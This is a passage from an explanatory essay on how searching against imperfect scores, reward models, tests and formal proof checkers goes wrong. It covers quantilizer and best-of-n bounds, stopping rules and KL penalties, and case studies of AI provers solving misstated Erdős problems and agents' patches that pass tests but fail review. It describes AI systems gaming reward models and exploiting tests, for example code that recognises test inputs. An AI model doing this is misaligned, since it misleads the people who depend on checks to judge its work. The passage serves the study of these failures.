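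*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes this out as a formula. Apart from ties at the threshold, each action in the top fraction gets probability $P(x)/q$, and every other action gets zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(x) \ge 0$ is the harm done by action $x$, and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[c]}{q}.$$

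A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary outputs can raise the expected harm at most a hundredfold, even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful or what the score leaves out. Best-of-100 sampling has the same guarantee, since it also makes each output at most a hundred times as likely. The quantilizer's pick scores slightly higher, beating 99.5% of ordinary outputs on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

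### What the bounds leave open

Both bounds are multiples of what the generator already does, so they help little if exploits are common. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, whose true value averages 0.31 under the generator. In one version, the score overrates two outputs that the generator rarely produces. The true value of the highest-scoring output then averages 0.67 with ten draws, 0.29 with a hundred and 0.10 with a thousand. In the other version, the score overrates a worthless output that the generator produces half the time. Two draws lower the average to 0.18, and ten lower it almost to zero. Ten draws are a very mild search, at most 1.4 nats, but they lower the average further than a thousand draws do in the first version.

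The bounds also allow great harm if a single exploit is bad enough. Suppose that one design in a million would collapse onto a crowded riverbank and do as much harm as a million good bridges do good. The expected harm from a random design then equals the benefit of one good bridge. For the best of a hundred designs, it could equal the benefit of a hundred good bridges, which is still within the guarantee that harm rises at most a hundredfold.

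How often people run the search matters too. Users send language models billions of queries a day, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that at this scale even rare unsafe behaviour is bound to occur. If one output in a million is an exploit, a single best-of-100 search, such as one for a town's bridge design, has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning one, but a service that ran ten million best-of-100 searches a day could return up to a thousand a day.

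A quantilizer also needs a distribution that people have reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such distributions come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. It cautions that making the quantilizer more selective will seem to improve its performance while the risk grows, until it fails, possibly without warning. Records of what people have done might serve as the trusted distribution for familiar tasks, but the only distribution available for carbon lattices is the design program's own, and the original question was whether to trust that.

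Still, the exploits that matter most in a moderate search are ones that people can find. To keep the risk below 5% at n = 100, exploits together must make up less than one in 2,000 of the generator's outputs. The engineers could be 90% confident of this after checking about 4,600 ordinary designs and finding no exploits. If they check the search's winners instead, as in recalibration, they need only 45 designs for the same confidence, because high-scoring exploits show up among the winners.

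### When wrong answers vary more than correct ones

The bounds describe the worst possible score. A typical score is better because it favours correct answers on average. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied what happens as such a search grows, treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer in the pool and the highest-scoring wrong one.

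Suppose that sound bridge designs all sag a little, while most unsound ones sag badly and a few are unusually stiff. If we compare one sound design with one unsound design, the sound one usually sags less. But in a large pool, the stiffest unsound design may well sag less than any sound one.

Let the scores of correct answers be normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. For small n the difference in means matters most, but the term containing $\sigma$ keeps growing. If correct answers score higher on average and wrong ones vary more, the highest wrong score catches up when

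$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n},$$

which gives a crossover at

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a mean gap of 2 and a spread gap of 0.5, the crossover is at $e^8$, or about 3,000 draws. With the same spread gap but a mean gap of 1, it is at $e^2$, or about 7 draws. Halving the average advantage of correct answers makes the safe search about 400 times smaller.

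The formula is rough because it ignores how many answers are correct and uses an approximation that is poor for small pools. The following table comes from a more direct calculation for the same two gaps. The calculation assumes that half the generator's answers are correct and that the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones.

| Number of draws | Winner correct, mean gap 2 | Winner correct, mean gap 1 |
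|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% |
| 10 | 86% | 63% |
| 100 | 86% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 72% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 42% | 1% |

For the smaller gap, the formula comes close to the best search size, which is about five draws, and a search of 100 draws already does harm. For the larger gap, accuracy peaks at 87% with around 30 draws, a hundredth of what the formula gives. But accuracy then declines slowly, and at 3,000 draws the winner is still much more likely to be correct than a random answer, so someone using this better score loses little by searching too much.

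Wrong answers plausibly vary more in score than correct ones, because correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones range from gibberish to convincing arguments with one false step. But other patterns are possible. If both kinds vary equally in score and correct answers score higher on average, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer approaches 100% as the search grows. If correct answers vary more but score lower on average, a small search reduces accuracy, while a large enough one improves it.

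Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored 10,000 answers for each combination with several leading reward models. In one tally, correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of combinations. In 71%, correct answers scored higher on average and the scores of wrong answers also varied more, a pattern that should eventually make search harmful.

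Averaged over all the problems, however, accuracy with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B rose from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192, and it also rose for the other reward models in the same table. On most problems, then, either the crossover lay beyond 8,192 draws or the losses were small. On the problems where search became harmful, accuracy with that reward model fell from 16% to 5%. Yano and colleagues grouped these problems together because accuracy on them declined, so the size of the fall is less informative than the fact that it did not show in the averages.

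The crossover also varies greatly with the reward model and the task. On GSM8K answers, the pooled averages for one reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, imply a crossover at roughly 20 draws. For another reward model scoring a weaker language model's answers to competition mathematics, the two spreads were so close that the crossover lay beyond any feasible search. These numbers are only rough estimates, because pooling mixes easy problems with hard ones and because, in most of the sets of scores that Yano and colleagues examined, a statistical test rejected a normal curve more than half the time.

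### How often moderate search does harm

In experiments published in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a reward model trained to imitate a "gold standard" score, then checked the results with the gold standard itself. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this decline was less pronounced for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

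Later work has revised this picture. Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n selection with a KL formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper limit. The rise and fall is also one of several possible shapes. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which true quality keeps improving, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Yano and colleagues found the same four shapes by a different route. A gold-standard reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, whereas most of the newer experiments use problems with known answers.

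The best evidence on how often moderate selection fails comes from Gui and colleagues, who tested searches of up to 32 draws on five tasks. Only a few combinations of reward model and task failed, all in programming, but the harm was sometimes large. Between one draw and 32, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points with the reward models Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, and by 8 points with Nemotron-340B, a far larger model. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy rose at two draws and then fell 6 points by 32. In the other tasks, the objection would have misled anyone who took it as a reason not to search.

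Small changes in how engineers use a reward model can also matter. Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model answers to competition mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four draws and had fallen by 6 points at 256. They found no statistically clear decline when they included the questions, or when they masked the questions but kept the normal layout. The decline may therefore have come from the changed layout rather than the missing information.

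They also proved that accuracy can decline as the search grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring answers are less often correct than lower-scoring ones. A search of size n depends mainly on the top 1/n of that ranking. At n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores, which barely affects ordinary measures of a reward model's accuracy. A defect confined to the top 1/100,000 of the ranking has almost no effect on a search of size 100. In one simulation, the errors were heavy-tailed enough that search must eventually become useless, but results were still improving at 512 draws.

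That is reassuring for someone who has tested a hundred answers and plans to draw a hundred, but it gives no assurance about drawing ten thousand. Gui and colleagues advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

A score can also be useless without being harmful. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) took a checker that judged GSM8K answers correctly and degraded it by controlled amounts. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and 21% of the answers were correct. Hou used each version of the checker to pick one answer to each question.

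| Checker | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 77% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 53% |
| 30% reversed | 29% |
| 50% reversed | 21% |
| Checks only the format of the answer | 21% |

A checker that is right nine times in ten loses more than two-fifths of the possible gain. Most of the loss comes from hard questions, as we would expect from the pass/fail calculation. Random mistakes don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer, so even the worst of these checkers does no worse than picking at random. The format check measures something real but was just as useless for selecting answers. A majority vote among the 32 answers, which requires no checker, got 46% right.

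### Stopping early

If a search helps at first and does harm later, the natural remedy is to stop in between. It is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising even after the search starts to do harm.

Karwowski and colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, such as a grid with an exit in one corner, where they could compute the true reward exactly. Training against an imperfect reward eventually lowered the true one in 19.3% of their experiments. They also found a rule that always stops training before this happens, provided people can say how wrong the imperfect reward might be.

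Their explanation is geometric. The agent's possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The bridges that trade durability for strength are a simple case. The rule stops training once the proxy is improving so slowly that a true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy could be falling.

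The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the possible true rewards it allows for would have kept rising without it. If the true reward lies at a wider angle than people assumed, the rule may give no protection. It therefore suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

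Yano and colleagues tried a stopping rule for best-of-n that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores seen so far and assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule stops at the estimated crossover. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and a maximum of 8,192 draws, it saved 28% of the computation without lowering overall accuracy. On the problems where search became harmful, it raised accuracy from 4% to 8%. Stopping at 32 draws would have given 16%, so the rule recovered about a third of the loss.

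Gui and colleagues instead used problems with known answers to choose a maximum search size for each task and reward model, then tested it on other problems. This limit gained an average of 9 percentage points over always taking the best of 32 in the six combinations of task and reward model that failed, but less than 1 point across all 65. Favouring high-ranked answers without always taking the top one worked about as well. A moderate search therefore usually does little damage, and limiting its size can prevent most of that damage when people have known answers to test on.

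### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

Another remedy lowers the score of any output that the reward model may score unreliably. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with a second, smaller network. They trained it on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal state, so its prediction error is larger for strange answers. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to this error from each answer's score and kept the answer with the highest remaining score.

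They trained the small network only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any search size, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
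| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty clearly works. On BIG-Bench Hard, a search guided by the score alone had become almost worthless at 512 draws, and the penalty prevented much of that decline. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar-looking answer. Surprisingly, this did better than combining familiarity with the score on two of the three sets of questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding odd answers, and with a reward model this weak, the score added little or did harm.

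This applies Millidge's rule of assuming the worst when in doubt, but doesn't rely on the judge to notice the doubt. Like that rule, it rejects some good novel outputs. Yu and colleagues partly address this by setting the strength of the penalty so that an unusual answer can still win if its score is high enough. But the objection is that high scores for unusual answers may be misleading.

### Limiting drift from the generator

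Engineers often add a KL penalty in training to limit drift from the original generator, but a small KL divergence is a weaker guarantee of moderation than the factor of n.

Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of up to 3.6 nats from the base model and can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit above one in 10,000. A trained model with the same divergence could produce that exploit about 30% of the time and otherwise behave normally. Its divergence is still low because KL averages over all the outputs, and most of them haven't changed. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed rewards uses the same property of KL divergence. Two systems with equal KL divergence can therefore differ 3,000-fold in how likely they could make a rare exploit.

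Wahi gives an inequality for what a limit on drift can guarantee. Let $M$ be the difference between the largest and smallest errors the score makes on any output, and let $d$ be the KL divergence. The average error can then change by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

For a score between 0 and 1 whose errors span a range of 1, this inequality is informative only when the drift is very small. Choosing between two outputs can produce a drift of 0.19 nats, for which the inequality allows a change of up to 0.31. At 3.6 nats it allows a change of up to 1.34, which is more than the range of the errors, so it guarantees nothing.

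Distance from the generator also doesn't capture the direction of the difference. Wahi constructs a case in which a set of behaviours far from the generator is safer than a closer set, because the distant set avoids the output that the score overrates and the closer set favours it. Yu and colleagues object that the strictest methods of this kind restrict all unusual outputs equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, and in practice can rule out better answers that are only slightly unusual.

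Capping how much more likely any output can become, as a quantilizer does, protects better against rare exploits than capping the average increase, but it doesn't protect against common ones. KL penalties are still useful in training, where they also help preserve the model's other abilities, but a small KL divergence alone is poor evidence that a search was moderate.

### Searches that are larger than they look

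The factor of n applies to a single round of selection from a fixed generator. If engineers train the generator to imitate the winners and then search again, the factors multiply. One round of best-of-4 doesn't look like hard selection, since it makes an exploit at most four times as likely, but ten rounds can make it $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely. That is enough to turn a one-in-a-million exploit into the usual output.

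Reinforcement learning resembles this. In the method Hou used, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Each step covers 32 questions, and a standard run in the checker experiment had 80 steps, so the model wrote about 20,000 answers. An exploit that appears in one in a million answers probably never came up. In a run with a hundred million answers, it would appear about a hundred times, and if it works on many tasks, what the model learns from one can carry over to the others.

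Repetition is not always bad, because it averages out random mistakes. Hou's training had no measurable loss with a checker that reversed 10% of its verdicts, although selection with the same checker had lost 43% of its possible gain. Training avoided the loss because random reversals shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers without changing which is higher, and the training method rescales the rewards anyway. Even with 30% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, though these figures were measured at an earlier step and on a different set of questions.

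Systematic mistakes don't average out. When Hou rewarded only the format, the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose from 18% to only 26% in one run and 23% in the other. Training with the correct checker raised it to 44%. The bad criterion didn't make the model worse at arithmetic in this case, but evaluating it by the same criterion would have hidden the problem. Hou's first plots for these runs did use the training reward as the test, and the apparent accuracy stayed near 100% at all 80 steps.

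A larger training run weakens the objection if a familiar criterion makes random mistakes, because repetition makes the criterion safer, but strengthens it if the criterion makes the same mistake every time. A test suite with a missing case, or a reader who likes confident prose, is closer to the second kind.

Selection can also accumulate without any training. Engineers often improve a system by editing its written instructions and keeping the edits that score well. In one case Wahi describes, an edit raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23% to 80% because it added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the instructions. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that didn't change. Each later use of the instructions repeated the shortcut, whereas an exploit that wins a single best-of-n search affects only one answer.

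It is harder to tell how much search an agent has done. A coding agent might write a program, run the tests, read the error messages and revise its work forty times before handing it over, but the person who receives it sees only one attempt. The best-of-n bounds don't cover this case, even with n = 40, because they assume independent draws, and the agent's later attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones.

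Feedback can make a search much more likely to find a design that fools the test. Suppose a bridge has four parts, each of which comes in ten versions, and only one of the 10,000 combinations fools the load test. Forty independent draws include that combination about 0.4% of the time. But if each test reveals which parts are already in the deceptive version, the program can vary one part at a time and is certain to find the combination within forty tries. The same kind of feedback would help it find a good bridge just as quickly. Which one it finds depends on what the feedback measures, which in this example is the sag of the deck.

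Planning can hide much of the search from a reviewer. An agent may consider a thousand plans and present only the one it expects to score best. If the reviewer then compares three such plans, the visible search has a size of three, but each plan was already selected from a thousand. The count should start from the kind of outputs on which people tested the criterion and include all the training, revision and planning since then. That total may be small for a person choosing among a few answers from a model whose ordinary answers people have already checked, but not for an agent that has trained against the same tests it now runs forty times per task.

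## Evidence from mathematics: correct proofs of unintended statements

Familiar criteria should work best in mathematics, since checking a proof doesn't depend on a record of similar proofs. If correct answers there still aren't what the asker intended, the question is probably at fault rather than the check.

### The 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a huge number of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia includes a checker that reads answers in ordinary language. The checker accepted 212 answers, which human mathematicians then graded.

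| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

So 13 of the 63 correct answers (21%) addressed the intended problem. Many of the other 50 were trivial. Eight of the 13 had solutions already in the literature, so only five seemed to be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate, partly because the 13 include those eight and "open" is only the database's label.

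Most of the misses came from conventions, such as which accepted meaning of "complete" or "convolution" a problem uses. Bloom's site explains its choices, but Aletheia was not given those explanations. In other cases, a copying error or missing condition, introduced by Erdős or on the website, made the problem too easy.

In Erdős-75, Erdős himself made the mistake. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite piece contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial answer by applying a theorem from 2020. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues learned that the graph was also supposed to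 have only $\aleph_1$ points. The problem on the website was copied accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out that condition, although he had stated the problem correctly in 1982 and in another 1995 paper.

A second DeepMind model answered a stronger version of the question, also without the condition. Its solution, after human corrections, uses a graph with $2^{\aleph_1}$ points, a strictly larger infinity. Nobody had specified the graph's size, and it ended up far from what people wanted. This resembles Russell's argument about variables that an objective leaves out, except that no score rewarded a larger graph here.

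A formal proof checker would not have caught this. Lean, the most widely used one in this work, is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows. A Lean proof of Erdős-75 as printed in 1995 would pass, correctly, because the printed statement is true. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with flawed or misread problems, and that an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended problem. Writing a problem in Lean forces somebody to choose between the meanings of "complete" before the search starts. That might have prevented many of the convention errors, but only if the person choosing knew what Erdős meant.

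### Why the share was so low

The result fits the objection's conclusion, since a correct answer to one of these problems was poor evidence that it addressed the intended question. But the result can be explained without an extreme search. Aletheia returned at most one answer per problem, and most of its misreadings look like those of a student unfamiliar with the notation.

Aletheia correctly answered the intended problem 1.9% of the time and an unintended one 7.1% of the time. The 7.1% rate isn't especially alarming for a system that didn't know the conventions. The intended share of its correct answers is low mostly because it solved so few problems as intended, as one would expect for problems that had stayed open. If a model solved 80% of a set of textbook exercises as intended and had the same 7.1% rate of unintended solutions, its intended share would be 92%.

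Keeping only the correct proofs still selected for misreadings that make a hard problem easy, because these are much more likely to lead to a correct proof than misreadings that leave it hard. Any filter for correctness has this effect on hard problems, however few answers each problem gets.

People did eventually recognise the unintended answers, as an optimist can point out, but it took a lot of work. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and most difficult step was establishing whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it. Their count of intended solutions was substantially higher before this step.

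### Strange answers that count

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$. The model used infinite sequences of number systems from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$.

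The conjecture rules out every fixed $\varepsilon$, however small, so even an exponent that small disproves it. Erdős had also offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, so Bloom wrote that the AI had "unambiguously" solved the problem. This is a good case for the optimist, because the construction surprised experts and the old question still applied to it without difficulty. Bloom did think that some people in the field might be a little disappointed, since a proof would probably have required powerful new geometric tools.

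Erdős-728 shows that a partly unintended answer can be a step towards the intended one. It asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be if

$$a!\,b! \;\text{ divides }\; n!\,(a+b-n)!.$$

Without further conditions, this has trivial solutions. If $a = n$, the two sides are equal for every $b$, and the gap is $b$, which can be arbitrarily large. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ would exclude such cases, but the website's wording left the intended question unclear.

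*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one reading of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had formalized it in Lean. Participants on the website's forum discussed what the problem should mean and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that too, so in this case stating the intended question clearly was enough.

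It isn't always clear which question Erdős intended. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős-124. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not appear to address the harder version in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have been thinking of the harder problem and written it down wrong, but noted that the original paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it.

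The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that smooth flows with no outside force always stay smooth. The other two, which explicitly allow a smooth outside force, are that a flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of breakdown, or blowup, with such a force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

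According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of Lean problems that Google DeepMind maintains, the proof establishes both breakdown statements. OpenAI's formal version used the collection's existing statement with only small technical changes. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) classifies the result as resolving a specified form of the problem.

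OpenAI's September result left open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. But the prize terms explicitly allowed a force, so the result relied on a permitted reading of the problem, not a loophole. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then proved blowup without a force, with heavy AI assistance, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The September search was far larger than the one in the Erdős study, yet it produced an answer that the people who set the problem had said they would accept.

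### Misstated problems and how often provers exploit them

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that differs from what its author intended. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives an example from Erdős-507, which concerns the smallest triangle that a set of points must contain. The formal version allowed negative areas and let a triangle use the same point twice, which gives it an area of zero. A proof about such triangles doesn't establish anything about the intended ones.

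Such errors are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected cases, about half of which misrepresented an accurate informal statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) counts 511 fixes to the same collection by October 2026, when it contained 3,604 formalised statements.

Most errors, however, don't make a problem easier. An audit of 100 statements in the collection, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and only three weakened the claim. Even so, when DeepMind runs automated provers across the collection, it finds that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations".

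These findings are compatible because provers select for easy statements. Suppose that 3% of the open conjectures in a collection are easy because they were misstated, and that a prover settles all of these but only 2% of the sound ones. About 60% of the conjectures it settles would then be misstated. If a better prover settled 20% of the sound conjectures, the figure would fall to 13%. Misstated conjectures can be overrepresented among a prover's successes even if it doesn't look for errors, because it fails on most of the sound ones.

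*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for Lean proofs. The agent solved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and experts checked each solved statement against the original. For two of them, the agent's first proofs exposed an ambiguity in the word "density", which means roughly the fraction of whole numbers that belong to a set. This fraction may not approach a single value as one counts higher, in which case mathematicians distinguish an upper density from a lower one. After people amended the statements, the agent solved the new versions too.

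Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) later reviewed those nine statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The statements belong to seven problems, and they counted four of the problems as unambiguously resolved. For the first part of Erdős-741, the agent had disproved the claim on one reading of "density" and proved it on another, and the claim remains open on a third. A reader who heard only that the agent had correctly settled the question wouldn't know whether the answer was yes or no.

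The agent also solved an unintended version of a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. It solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample. The researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved it correct.

Simple safeguards can help. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, then required the agent to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. The agent proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged correctly stated and previously unproven. They don't say whether the reviewers also rejected other proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026), which turns the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark, states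 that at least some are likely misformalised.

The risk is greater when the system that writes the proof also writes the formal statement. On 509 hard problems, *AIProver* (2026) produced 205 complete results that were faithful to their sources and 173 complete, compiling results that were not, so 54% of its complete results proved the intended statement. Its developers had tuned the system over ten rounds on those same problems, so the share may well be lower on new ones.

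Human reviewers also miss errors in the statements. For the *Annals* dataset, people formalised and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal, and repeated audits by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. Seven other theorems were false as published because the papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones. The audits support Leike's hope that AI can help people find flaws they would miss.

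No reviewer could resolve every ambiguity. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that an AI translator would have to determine whether the expressions in a text are well defined, and that no program can do this in general, even given a solution to the halting problem. This limit concerns arbitrary texts. As in the reply to Wentworth's halting example, people who pose a problem can choose wording they know how to interpret.

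### Fixing the reading in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom did this for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on the website. Where a problem was vague enough to contain several questions, he picked the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. Fifty of the formal statements came from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Where the collection had several for one problem, Bloom picked the most representative. An automatic system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

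The benchmark also prevents a submission from changing the question. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* notes that when a formal problem asks for a number and lets the solver define the answer, the definition can make the target reflexive. For example, a solver asked for the largest possible size of some set could define its answer as "the largest possible size of that set" and prove that the two are equal. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs or disproofs of fixed statements, and their checker requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to match the trusted copy exactly.

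With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. In his summaries, Bloom treats all five results as solutions to the intended problems.

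All five proofs were of the intended statements, compared with 13 of Aletheia's 63, but the model was also much stronger than Aletheia, and five is a small number. The method also requires rare expertise, since few people know these problems as well as Bloom does. It is still practical because a conjecture usually takes only a few lines to state. Bloom had to check those lines only once, before the search began, and that check applied to every proof a model might submit, however long or strange.

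## Evidence from software tests and AI judges

A proof of a correctly worded conjecture covers every case, but programmers rarely have a criterion that complete. They usually judge a program by running tests, which compare its results on example inputs with the expected ones. They write these tests with ordinary human code in mind. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried, or be so badly written that nobody wants to maintain it.

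### Patches that pass and patches people would accept

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An AI agent reads a report and writes a patch (a proposed change to the project's code). An automated grader then runs tests that came with the original human fix. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code.

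METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed patches for 95 of the reports. These patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches humans had written.

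On average, 56% of the AI patches passed the tests. METR's raw figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the passing patches. But they would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which their own projects had once accepted. A passing AI patch was therefore a little over half as likely to be acceptable as a passing human one.

Passing the tests was weaker evidence of quality for the agents' patches than for human code, but this result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a review, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old.

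METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives more detail on why. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. Reviewers read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found that none could be merged without changes.

| Problem found by the reviewers | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
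|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

A pass was good evidence that the main function worked but almost no evidence about anything else, since the other problems were about as common among the patches that passed as among those that failed. Four patches is a very small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if the tests didn't measure these other qualities and achieving them didn't make passing harder. The reviewers guessed that a passing patch would take another 26 minutes to fix, on tasks that had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

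### Three causes of an unintended pass

The rejected patches had different faults. Missing documentation is an *omitted requirement*, something the project wants but no test checks. A patch that fixes the reported problem but breaks another part of the program contains an *honest error* that the tests missed. A program can also *exploit* the test, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer.

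Requirements that the tests omit are weak evidence for the objection. Its first premise is that such requirements exist, but tests of human code omit requirements too. Search makes an omission worse only when the omitted requirement conflicts with passing the tests, as durability conflicted with strength in the bridge example. Documentation doesn't obviously conflict with anything the tests measure.

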